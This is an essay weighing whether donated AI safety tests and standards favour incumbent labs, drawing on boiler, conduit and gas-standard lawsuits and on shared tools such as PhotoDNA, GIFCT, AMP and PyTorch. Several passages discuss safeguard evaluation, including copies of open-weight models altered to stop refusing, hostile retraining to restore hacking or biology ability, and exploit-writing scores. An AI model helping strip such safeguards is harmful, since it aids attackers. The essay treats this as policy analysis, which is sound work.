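Open-weight developers have more reason to worry about the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard. Under the standard, frontier models should withstand common attacks, using defences that several developers already use in production. Three of FAR.AI's five recommendations for meeting it (monitoring a model's reasoning, monitoring its internal signals, and filtering inputs and outputs) require control of the running model. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. It also attributes the strongest results to layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in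 2025, so these two companies' methods could become the official minimum without either company having donated anything.

However, this standard doesn't favour incumbents as a group, because Google's model fell short of it. A government office could also meet the standard with an open-weight model if testers attacked the whole system the office runs, including its filters. A procurement rule should explicitly allow this.

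### Scoring each model both ways

Evaluators would have to test every model with and without outside filters to find out how much of a gap comes from hosting. The invented figures below are the shares of harmful requests that get a useful answer.

| | Without outside filters | With outside filters |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 30% | 2% |
| Open-weight model | 35% | 3% |

If testers use each model as a wrongdoer would find it, with filters on the hosted model and none on the open-weight one, the hosted model answers 2% of the requests and the open-weight model answers 35%. The gap is five points when neither model has filters and one point when both do, so nearly all of the reported difference comes from the filters that hosting provides. If the open-weight model had answered 80% of the requests without filters, most of the difference would come from the model.

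Publishing only the 3% figure or only the 35% figure misleads some readers. The 3% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that will use filters. A police force worried about bomb-makers needs the 35% figure, because bomb-makers won't use filters.

Outsiders can measure three of the four, but only the host can turn off its own filters. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for its models without safety guardrails, mainly to show their full capabilities. Other companies could do the same. Gray Swan has added a result for Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be a version with Gray Swan's own protection. Comparing it with the result for ordinary Nemotron would show how much protection a third party can add to an open model.

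Donated classifiers help with this part of the problem by letting a firm that uses an open-weight model buy less protection from a host. They would lower its score in the right-hand column but would not change the score in the left-hand column.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to lower that number by limiting what its model learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability had risen during the later training, although nobody was teaching it on purpose. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. It didn't go back and filter all of K3's earlier training data.

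Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33%. The new training therefore raised the score by 57.5 percentage points, and the filtering lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the increase.

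That is a modest safeguard, and a rough calculation shows how modest. The chance that a request produces a working attack is

chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model can do the task.

If a hosted model can do 90% of the tasks but its safeguards fail only 2% of the time, the result is 1.8%. For a copy of K3.1 Pro that someone has altered to stop refusing, it is 100% × 81%, or 81%. To match the hosted model by filtering alone, Moonshot would have had to cut the model's ability to under 2%. (A patient attacker could improve the odds against the hosted model by asking fifty times, but the host might close the account first.)

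Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on an internal test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, did find that the earlier K3 was well behind the newest frontier models. But K3 assisted with offensive hacking "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse more, whether or not it released the weights.

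Filtering helps little if someone can easily train the ability back in, and Maier's account includes no test of this. The best-known evidence concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues kept text related to biological threats out of training from the start. The filtering withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, outperforming earlier methods applied after training by more than ten times. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

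This is encouraging for open-weight developers, but those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion. Hacking knowledge is probably also harder to filter out than biology knowledge. A model can be a good assistant without knowing most facts about pathogens, but hacking requires many of the same skills as programming.

### Whether donated tools can register what a model doesn't know

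Most of the labs' free tools would give a developer little credit for filtering its training data, because they test whether a model is willing to help with a harmful request, not whether it is able to. If a filtered model confidently gave an unworkable recipe for a nerve agent, Petri's judge would probably mark it down for cooperating, and Llama Guard would probably label the answer unsafe. The model's willingness to help is a real flaw, but neither tool would record that the recipe was useless.

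Under FAR.AI's scoring, an attack succeeds only if the answer contains at least half of the harmful elements on a checklist, so a model that doesn't know them would usually pass. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the details were accurate, so a plausible but wrong detail could still count against the model.

Tests of ability, like Moonshot's, directly measure the effect of filtering, and evaluators can run such tests on Inspect. Measuring whether the effect lasts is harder, because somebody has to retrain the model as an attacker would. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI describes doing this with its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, which it trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed model that was below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk. So an incumbent has published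 a method that suits open-weight developers fairly well, perhaps because it had open models of its own to release.

A small developer can copy the method but would have to pay for the training and for people who know how to do it. The Safety Gap Toolkit, a 2025 project by Dombrowski and colleagues for evaluating the hidden dangers of open-source models, might help somewhat. FAR.AI used it as the starting point for some of its own test questions.

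Regulators still have time to choose a fairer test, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. They could ask hosts for results under attack with their filters on, and open-weight developers for results after hostile retraining. Open-weight developers would then get credit for filtering their training data well, but not for only training a model to refuse requests.

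## Safety codes and standards committees in older industries

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company losing business because an incumbent's safety test treated its model unfairly, probably because the tests are too new. Safety standards for boilers, electrical wiring and gas heaters are much older, and companies in those industries have gone to court over standards they said competitors had used against them. Three of these disputes reached the US Supreme Court between 1961 and 1988.

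### The boiler code

The best-documented abuse of a safety code is described in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society, a nonprofit, then had more than 90,000 members. Its boiler code was officially advisory, but 46 states and all but one of Canada's provinces had adopted it.

A boiler that runs dry can explode, so the code required heating boilers to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 the company won the business of Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime M&M customer.

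John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the two men drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it, and ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed it to Hardin, who answered the letter he had helped write. He treated his answer as "unofficial", which meant that he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

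Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. The appeals court pointed out that this doesn't follow. The code specified the water level at which the fuel had to stop, and a device with a delay can meet that requirement if it sits high enough. If the water falls an inch a minute and the delay is 30 seconds, a device that triggers an inch above the required level will stop the fuel with half an inch to spare.

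M&M's salespeople told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel learned about the letter months later from a former customer. When it complained, the subcommittee, which James now chaired, stood by the main part of Hardin's answer. In June 1972 the full committee wrote that the code wasn't meant to ban time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. ASME investigated two years later, after an article in the Wall Street Journal, and concluded that all of its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued. By the time of the trial, it had sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

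The justices ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable for what its officials did with its apparent authority, even if ASME gained nothing. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise all of its officials, and that a narrower rule would reward it for staying ignorant. Justice Powell objected in his dissent that the trial court had ordered ASME to pay over $7 million, while M&M had settled for $725,000. He had a point, because the nonprofit faced a bill about ten times that of the company that gained from the letter. The appeals court had already found the $7 million excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

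The U.S. Supreme Court also quoted a 1973 internal M&M memo in which a colleague recommended that James keep his job. The colleague credited him with "influencing the various code making bodies to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products", called this a planned strategy, and cited the company's market share of more than 70% as evidence that it had worked. The colleague had reason to exaggerate, and M&M may also have made good cutoffs. But the memo makes it hard to see the letter as one employee's lapse.

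### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association revises its National Electrical Code every three years. Many state and local governments write the code into law with little or no change, and many insurers refuse to cover buildings that don't conform to it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. A maker of plastic conduit asked the association to approve that too, and one of its professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

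According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, and few had the technical documents needed to follow it.

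The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164. The steel companies spent a little over $100,000 on the recruits' membership and travel, or roughly $435 per recruit. The plastic company appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them.

This case is less clear-cut than the boiler letter because there was some scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury also found that Allied Tube acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A fair process in 1980 might well also have started with low buildings, since the fear mainly concerned tall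 ones.

The jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The award covered only sales lost because the company's product lacked approval, not losses caused by governments writing the code into law. A safety standard can therefore do serious commercial damage through buyers alone. This matters for AI because the largest buyers may ask for a particular test long before any legislature does.

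Allied Tube's main defence was that American companies may jointly lobby the government, even for laws that hurt their competitors. It argued that influencing the code was a kind of lobbying because so many governments adopt it. The justices rejected this argument 7–2, saying that a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature, and that obeying its rules is no defence if the rules don't prevent biased decisions. By the same reasoning, an AI lab is free to ask California to require the test it prefers, but has much less protection if it gets the same result by packing a private standards committee.

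### The gas seal

The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, a small Illinois manufacturer, submitted its ceramic burner twice without getting the seal. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961, the company sued the association and ten of its members, six of which made burners themselves. It claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that competitors influenced the tests.

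Two others were gas utilities, and they made the seal almost compulsory. Radiant Burners alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without it, and nobody would buy a burner they couldn't get gas for, however good it was.

The trial court dismissed the complaint without a trial, so these facts were never proved in this case. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because it saw no harm to the public at large. In a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and allowed the case to continue. It held that a joint refusal to supply gas was the sort of restraint the law forbids, even if the victim is a single firm too small to matter to the economy.

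The court based its opinion on the refusal to supply gas and didn't say whether biased tests alone would have been enough. A comparable AI case would need a similar refusal, such as the big cloud companies agreeing not to rent computing power to any developer whose model hadn't passed a particular test. Without such an agreement, a start-up that fails the test can still look for customers who don't care about the result.

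### How the cases fit the argument about donated tools

All of these standards dealt with real dangers, which is why people trusted them. Applying them took technical judgment, and companies with something to sell took part in it, or allegedly did in the case of the gas seal. Most buyers couldn't check the result. A gas company in Brooklyn could have hired its own engineers to study time delays, but it was much easier to believe ASME.

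The table matches the cases to the five premises of the entrenchment argument.

| Premise | Hydrolevel | Allied Tube | Radiant Burners (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 46 states had adopted the code | Many governments used the code | Gas utilities used the seal |
| Embedding | A competitor's executive helped to write the answer | Competitors outvoted a professional panel's recommendation | Competitors influenced the tests |
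| Persistence | Customers stayed wary after the correction | Full approval took until 1987 | Radiant applied twice and failed to get the seal |
| Recognition | Buyers treated ASME's letter as proof | Insurers and inspectors relied on the code | Utilities refused gas to burners without the seal |
| Asymmetry | M&M's device had no time delay | Steel already had approval | Approved burners could still get gas |

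Recognition is the strongest part of all three cases but, so far, one of the weakest parts of the argument about AI. No published AI law names a donated tool, so a developer can use a different test. The comparison is least certain on persistence, because the cases show how long a bad decision lasted but not how hard it would have been to leave the standard. A state that has written a code into law must change the law to leave it, whereas a company can stop using Petri at any time.

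Open tools also make this kind of abuse easier to detect. Hydrolevel took months to find out that the letter existed and four years to find out who had written it, whereas a start-up that scores badly on Petri can immediately check the test itself. Mistakes might also be corrected faster. ASME took just over 13 months to withdraw the claim that its code ruled out time delays, while Petri has had a new version every few months. But a start-up's model that spends 13 months under suspicion may be obsolete by the time anyone clears it.

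In other ways, an AI company's rivals are worse off than the three plaintiffs, who all accused their competitors of deliberately acting together. In Hydrolevel, the justices noted that the case didn't involve an honest interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds. A lab whose test happens to suit its own models hasn't conspired with anyone, so antitrust law would probably offer a rival little help, even if the rival lost as many sales as Hydrolevel did.

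A rival that lost business because of a standard several labs wrote together would have a better legal case than one that lost business because Anthropic gave away Petri. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in Allied Tube that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". The White House accord and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could both lead to agreements of this kind, though that doesn't make either project unlawful. In the same opinion, the Court said that private safety standards can be good for competition when experts decide on the merits and the procedures keep out bias.

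The boiler case also suggests that critics may focus too much on who wrote a tool. The boiler code's wording did not rule out time delays, but M&M got what it wanted by influencing one answer about what the code meant. The equivalent decisions for a donated tool come after its release, such as which scenarios to add or whether an unusual but harmless answer should count as a failure. A company could give up its copyright and still keep most of the influence that matters if its employees continue to make those decisions.

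### How common such influence is

Court cases can't show how often companies abuse safety standards, because honest decisions and undiscovered abuses leave no court records. A dispute reaches the Supreme Court only if the victim finds out what happened, has the evidence and can afford years of litigation.

According to Powell's dissent, ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer among 25,000 would be a rate of 0.004%, but ASME's own investigation missed this one, so nobody knows how many others there were. The cases prove that a company can capture a respected safety body, but they don't justify assuming that most such bodies, or most AI standards groups, are captured.

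Studies that follow many firms avoid this problem, although they measure influence rather than abuse. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) followed the same firms over time in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the international organisation that writes standards for mobile phone networks. Firms that took part in outside technical consortia later contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications. Once a firm had become central to the committees, it could also get existing specifications changed. A formal committee with open rules may therefore reflect relationships that its members formed elsewhere.

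Google takes part in, or helps to fund, several of the groups that work on AI standards and safety tools. If AI standards are set the way mobile phone standards were, Google will probably have more influence over a formal standard than its votes alone would give it, and a start-up that joins only the formal committee will join after much of the discussion is over.

Bar and Leiponen (2014) found that firms contribute work to open wireless standards partly to improve their position in a network of cooperating firms. A lab might plausibly donate a safety tool for the same reason, to gain a more central place among the people who will write the next standard. That would answer Stigler's puzzle about why an incumbent would subsidise newcomers.

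None of this shows that influential firms wrote bad standards or harmed their rivals. A company with good engineers will contribute more and deserve more influence. A company preparing a big push in a technology may also join outside groups and send more proposals to 3GPP at the same time, so the groups may not be the cause of the extra proposals. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) studied 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005 and the patents needed to build third-generation mobile networks. In those patents, firms connected through a consortium were significantly more likely to cite each other's earlier patents, so members were apparently building on each other's work. This cooperation is useful, but a firm outside the group may find that the standard depends on inventions it had no part in.

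The best evidence that small firms can gain from standards work comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *Scanning the Commons?* (2009), Waguespack and Fleming found that start-ups that took part in the IETF were more likely to go public or be acquired, which is usually what their investors want. Taking part may not explain the whole difference, since stronger start-ups may be the ones that can spare people to attend. Even so, the study is evidence against the view that standards committees simply serve big firms at the expense of small ones.

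The start-ups in that study could attend because the IETF lets anyone take part. A small AI company can't get the same benefit from a meeting of six chief executives or a White House preview that it wasn't invited to. Even when anyone can join a committee, finding the time is harder for a small company. One engineer who spends a day a week on a committee uses 2% of a ten-person company's working time, but a negligible share of Google's.

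### Rules that standards bodies adopted

Because of the Hydrolevel lawsuit, ASME began to publish every written technical question about its codes together with the answer. If Hardin had known that his answer would be published, he would have had to expect Hydrolevel's engineers to read it. The change also led ASME to find and correct technical errors in a few of its answers.

Most American standards bodies now follow broader rules from ANSI, which accredits them. ANSI requires open participation, a balance of interests, a response to objections and a way to appeal. For safety standards, its traditional test of balance is that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies an incentive to follow this kind of process by ending triple damages for those that do so and notify the government of their work. This dealt with much of Powell's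 worry about ruining nonprofits, but the companies that sit on the committees didn't get the same protection.

The American Gas Association worked under such rules too. Testifying for the association before a House committee, Agen (2023) said that consumers, manufacturers, utilities, installers, government bodies and testing laboratories all helped write gas appliance standards. The association has an interest in making its standards sound fair, and a list of participants doesn't show who had the most influence. But under a process like this, Radiant Burners could at least have complained to someone other than its competitors.

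The rules solve different problems. A balanced subcommittee wouldn't have stopped Hardin, because he never showed it his answer. Publication probably would have, and so would a rule against judging a competitor's product. In the conduit case, openness was part of the weakness, since anyone could join the association and vote, and nothing limited how many votes one industry could bring. Both organisations had some way to complain, but it didn't work in either. James chaired the subcommittee that reviewed Hydrolevel's complaint, and the fire association's board checked only whether the steel companies had broken a rule. An appeal isn't much use unless the people who hear it are independent and can review the substance of the decision.

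Some AI standards groups would struggle to meet ANSI's test of balance. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, companies and consultancies hold more than half of the places on Europe's AI standards committee. The committee could still pass if enough of those companies buy AI rather than sell it, because buyers would normally count as a separate interest. The six companies in the White House accord would fail under any reasonable classification, since all of them sell AI or the chips that run it.

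Fair procedures also take time. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe studied why the IETF took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. He compared proposed standards with the IETF's informational documents, which gave companies less to fight over. He linked the slowdown to conflicts between companies that stood to gain or lose from the choice of standard. Commercial interests on a committee can therefore cause deadlock as well as capture, because competitors are often strong enough to block each other.

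A slow committee makes a donated tool more attractive. If agreeing on a common test for deception takes two years, developers and customers will use whatever exists in the meantime, and may not want to switch afterwards. As a compromise, the committee could accept a donated test provisionally, publish objections to it, and have the approval expire on a set date unless members vote to renew it. The donor would then have to defend its test to its rivals while they could still get it changed.

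## Software and databases that large technology firms gave away

The companies in the boiler, conduit and gas disputes influenced standards without giving anything away. Large technology firms have released free code and data for decades, so their donations are closer precedents for donated AI tools. Five of these donations are old enough to show who gained, who kept control and whether rivals' costs rose or fell.

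### PhotoDNA and images of child abuse

In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a string of numbers called a hash, a kind of fingerprint. A platform can compare the hash of each uploaded image with a list of hashes of known child abuse images and block any match. Facebook started using PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020).

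Microsoft lets platforms use PhotoDNA for free but has not published it. Farid says he and his colleagues were "exceedingly cautious to control its distribution", because the software could just as easily search for other images that somebody wanted to suppress. Even so, Microsoft gained little say over what counts as harmful, because nonprofits such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep the lists of known images, and child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere.

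The Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023), which drew on workshops and interviews with about fifty specialists, calls hash matching "content-agnostic", meaning that it works the same way whatever the images show. It argues that such tools are generally easier to share than tools that detect one kind of content, such as hate speech, because platforms have different rules about that content. On this view, PhotoDNA, which uses hash matching, was among the easiest tools for a company to give away.

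Small platforms still had to wait more than a decade for their costs to fall. When Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security services to websites, gave its customers a free scanning tool, it complained that "you have to get big to get into the club" with access to such tools, and that platforms increasingly needed that access to get big. Facebook released its own matching software in 2019, so platforms no longer depended on Microsoft's. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) describes a service that lets smaller companies use the foundation's hash list to help them comply with Britain's Online Safety Act.

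A shared list also spreads mistakes. In 2008, a year before PhotoDNA, the Internet Watch Foundation wrongly listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the UK temporarily could not edit any Wikipedia page.

### The shared database of terrorist content

European politicians wanted a similar system for terrorist propaganda. Social media executives hesitated, because people disagree about what terrorism is and some governments call their opponents terrorists. But the EU was threatening to legislate, and by the end of 2016 the companies had announced a shared database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, now runs it.

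When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database with a label, and other members can check their own uploads against that hash. GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents.

Douek criticises the arrangement, but she gives the best example of how it helped a small firm. JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, was built by one young man in Poland, and supporters of Islamic State had begun to use it for propaganda. He had trouble moderating Arabic and could have removed everything in the language, but joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda and leave the rest alone. The shared tool probably protected free speech as well as saving money.

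Her main objection is that a few large companies' definitions spread to everyone else. When they decide that a video "glorifies" terrorism, a notoriously vague idea, they effectively decide for smaller members too. GIFCT replies that adding a hash doesn't remove anything automatically, and that each member applies its own rules to any match. That is technically true, but a small platform may not have the staff to check every match. It also can't inspect the database in advance, because a hash can't easily be turned back into a picture. A developer who distrusts Llama Guard can at least read its list of harms and run it on test messages.

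Outsiders know even less about the database. When Douek wrote, only members could see its contents, and nobody independent could audit it or challenge an entry. YouTube had by then deleted over a hundred thousand videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses. That was one platform's decision, but if a platform adds the hash of such a video to a shared database, every member can repeat the mistake.

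GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had since taken over management of the database from the member companies. It now publishes the criteria for adding content, which originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later expanded to attackers' livestreams and manifestos. Terrorism researchers led an outside review in 2024, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out their recommendations during 2025.

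The contents have changed less. "Glorification", the vaguest category, is still by far the largest. It made up 72% of the database according to Douek's 2021 slides and roughly 69% at the end of 2024, when 91% of hashes had a label describing behaviour and 76% of those labels were "glorification". Members can say whether they agree with a hash, but they had done so for only about 2% of hashes. Nearly all of that feedback was positive, though it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

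Control of GIFCT has also been slow to spread. A human rights assessment in 2021 recommended expanding the board beyond the four founders. At the end of 2024 the board was Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and GIFCT (2025) did not announce until December 2025 that members had elected Discord and Twitch. Amazon owns Twitch, so Discord is the only one of the five that isn't a technology giant or owned by one.

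TikTok's experience is perhaps the closest thing here to a complaint from a rival. The company, which competes directly with YouTube and Facebook, was trying to join by November 2019. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists TikTok and Anthropic among the seven companies that joined in 2025. The six-year gap doesn't prove that competitors kept TikTok out, since applicants must publish regular transparency reports and meet other conditions. But a board made up of an applicant's competitors can't easily dispel that suspicion.

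Overall, the database lowered costs for small platforms, and there is no good evidence that it won the founders any business. A bad entry mostly harms the people whose posts are removed. This could change if regulation makes the database hard to do without, as Douek warned about the EU's rules on terrorist content. Those rules generally give a platform one hour to remove a post after an official order, and a small forum facing that deadline will probably use whatever list is available.

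### Accelerated Mobile Pages

Google announced Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP) in October 2015 as free, open code for speeding up web pages on phones. Publishers made a stripped-down version of each article, and Google kept a copy on its own servers, so the page could appear almost as soon as a reader tapped the link. Readers liked it, and publishers who couldn't afford good mobile engineers got fast pages for little money.

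In February 2016 Google began showing articles in its AMP format in a prominent row of news stories at the top of its mobile search results, and publishers generally had to use AMP to appear there. A newspaper whose ordinary pages were just as fast still had to build and maintain a second version of its site. In January 2018 web developers published an open letter, signed by hundreds of people, asking Google to judge pages by their speed and not by whether they used AMP. That March, Google said it intended to open the row to other fast pages, but it took another three years to do so.

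Advertising rivals may have had a bigger complaint. Texas and other states alleged, in a lawsuit that began in 2020, that Google had designed AMP partly to obstruct header bidding, which lets publishers offer advertising space to several exchanges at once instead of favouring Google's. They also claimed that AMP pages earned publishers 40% less, and that Google had delayed non-AMP advertisements by a second to make AMP look better. Google denied that it had designed AMP to hurt header bidding. Whether or not the allegations are true, publishers paid for a second version of their pages because of a rule about search placement.

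AMP is an especially useful case for judging whether transferring control of a tool solves the problem, because Google changed who controlled the code and changed the search rule about its use at different times. In 2018 it replaced the single engineer who had led the project with a committee that included people from other companies. In October 2019 AMP joined the OpenJS Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open web software. The search rule stayed in place through both changes, so publishers had as much reason to use AMP in 2020 as in 2017.

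Google dropped the AMP requirement in the summer of 2021 and began considering measures that any page could do well on, such as how quickly its main content appeared. Twitter stopped sending its users to AMP pages later that year, and some publishers abandoned the format. So switching had never been very difficult, and publishers had stayed largely because Google, which wrote the tool, also decided what readers saw first.

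### PyTorch before and after Meta's transfer

PyTorch is free software for building and running neural networks, and almost 70% of machine learning papers that come with code use it. Meta developed PyTorch and controlled its direction until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named a governing board of AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

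PyTorch was already free for anyone to use and alter, so the transfer changed who controlled the software but not who had access to it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used the transfer to study how much control of the software matters to other companies. They traced every change to PyTorch's code from April 2020 to September 2023 and used email addresses and public profiles to work out where its 4,138 contributors worked. They also recorded whether each contributor had changed the code in each month.

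They expected chip makers to react most. A chip maker has to write special code to make PyTorch run well on its hardware, and that work loses its value if whoever controls PyTorch later drops support for the chip. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Companies that only use PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, have less to fear because they rely on its general features, which everyone needs.

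The table shows the share of contributors in each group who were active in an average month, calculated from Yue and Nagle's estimates. April to September 2022 is a separate period because Meta had told a few companies about the plan that spring.

| Contributors | Before | April–September 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| User firms | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
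| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Comparing chip makers before and after isn't enough, since something else might have changed at the same time. Yue and Nagle therefore calculated

(change for chip makers) − (change for user firms).

The rate among chip makers rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate among user firms fell by 1.3, a difference of 11.5 points. The small fall among user firms could easily be chance. Yue and Nagle describe the chip makers' rise as 47% because they divide it by the later rate, but the rate roughly doubled from its earlier level.

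ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer and made everyone more interested in AI, which might have affected chip makers more than other firms. To check, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a similar free program that Google still controlled. Chip makers' contributions there fell at about the same rate as those of other firms, so a general boom in AI doesn't explain the result. (Google counts as a chip maker in PyTorch, because nearly all its work there was on support for its own chips.)

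The evidence about everyone else is weaker. Outside companies as a whole contributed more after the transfer, but the increase relative to people with no known company affiliation wasn't statistically significant. Meta's contributions rose before the announcement and then dropped sharply, and whether they ended up below their original level depends on the comparison's starting month. Total work on PyTorch hardly grew. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no role in the study.

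Meta also kept some control of PyTorch. The new board dealt mainly with business matters, and as of July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes. Chip makers still behaved as though the transfer had made their investments safer. An AI start-up that only runs a donated safety test is like the firms that use PyTorch, and might not care much who controls the test. A start-up that spends months connecting its own agent to the test is more like a chip maker, and has a good reason to want a vote.

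The study measured only contributions, so it doesn't show how much rivals saved. But OpenAI and many start-ups have built products on PyTorch without paying Meta, and no regulator or customer demands that they use it. Giving PyTorch away seems to have made it easier for other firms to compete in AI, including with Meta.

### The advertising industry's consent framework

Many European websites show visitors a pop-up asking whether advertisers may use their data. A lot of these pop-ups follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, which IAB Europe launched in April 2018, a month before the EU began to enforce the GDPR. IAB Europe is a trade association for online advertising, and its members include large advertising companies. The framework turns a visitor's choices into a short code, called a TC String, and passes it to the companies that bid to show that visitor an advertisement.

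Publishers could follow the framework for free, though the companies that supplied the pop-ups and bought the advertising paid IAB Europe a yearly fee. The framework appealed to small news sites because they would otherwise have had to interpret a new and complicated law by themselves, then persuade hundreds of advertising firms to accept their interpretation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigned against the framework, said it reached 80% of the European internet.

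The framework was widely used, but it wasn't a good guide to the law. In 2020 the researchers Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos tested 560 websites that used an early version and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Twenty-seven websites in their study recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Some of these faults lay with the websites rather than the framework, but visitors would have seen a standard pop-up either way.

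The legal rulings came slowly:

- In February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority found that the framework broke the GDPR in several ways. It held IAB Europe partly responsible for the data in TC Strings, fined it €250,000 and ordered it to make changes.
- IAB Europe appealed, and in September 2022 a Brussels court, the Market Court, referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.
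- In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a TC String can be personal data, because companies can link it to a particular person's device. It also ruled that IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording people's choices, though not automatically for everything advertisers do afterwards.
- In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision because of procedural faults but reached much the same conclusions itself. It upheld the fine, and held that IAB Europe wasn't responsible for the advertising auctions that use the TC Strings.

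By then, seven years had passed since the launch. A website that adopted the framework in 2018 as a precaution had spent most of that time using a method that a regulator or a court considered unlawful in important respects. A small publisher had little chance of noticing the problem, and even if it had noticed, it would have struggled to sell advertising any other way.

The framework stayed in use, and IAB Europe revised it in 2023, partly to stop companies from personalising advertisements without consent. In January 2024 Google began requiring publishers who show its advertisements in Europe to use a Google-certified pop-up that works with the framework. Google, the largest buyer of the data, thus made the tool nearly compulsory while the case was still in court, although no data protection authority had asked for this.

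It is less clear whether rivals' costs rose. Publishers probably saved money by not designing their own systems, and small advertising firms could use the same TC Strings as Google. Visitors who thought their refusal would count lost the most. The worry for a start-up choosing an AI safety test is that a method can become normal, and even necessary for business, years before anyone with authority checks whether it does what the law requires.

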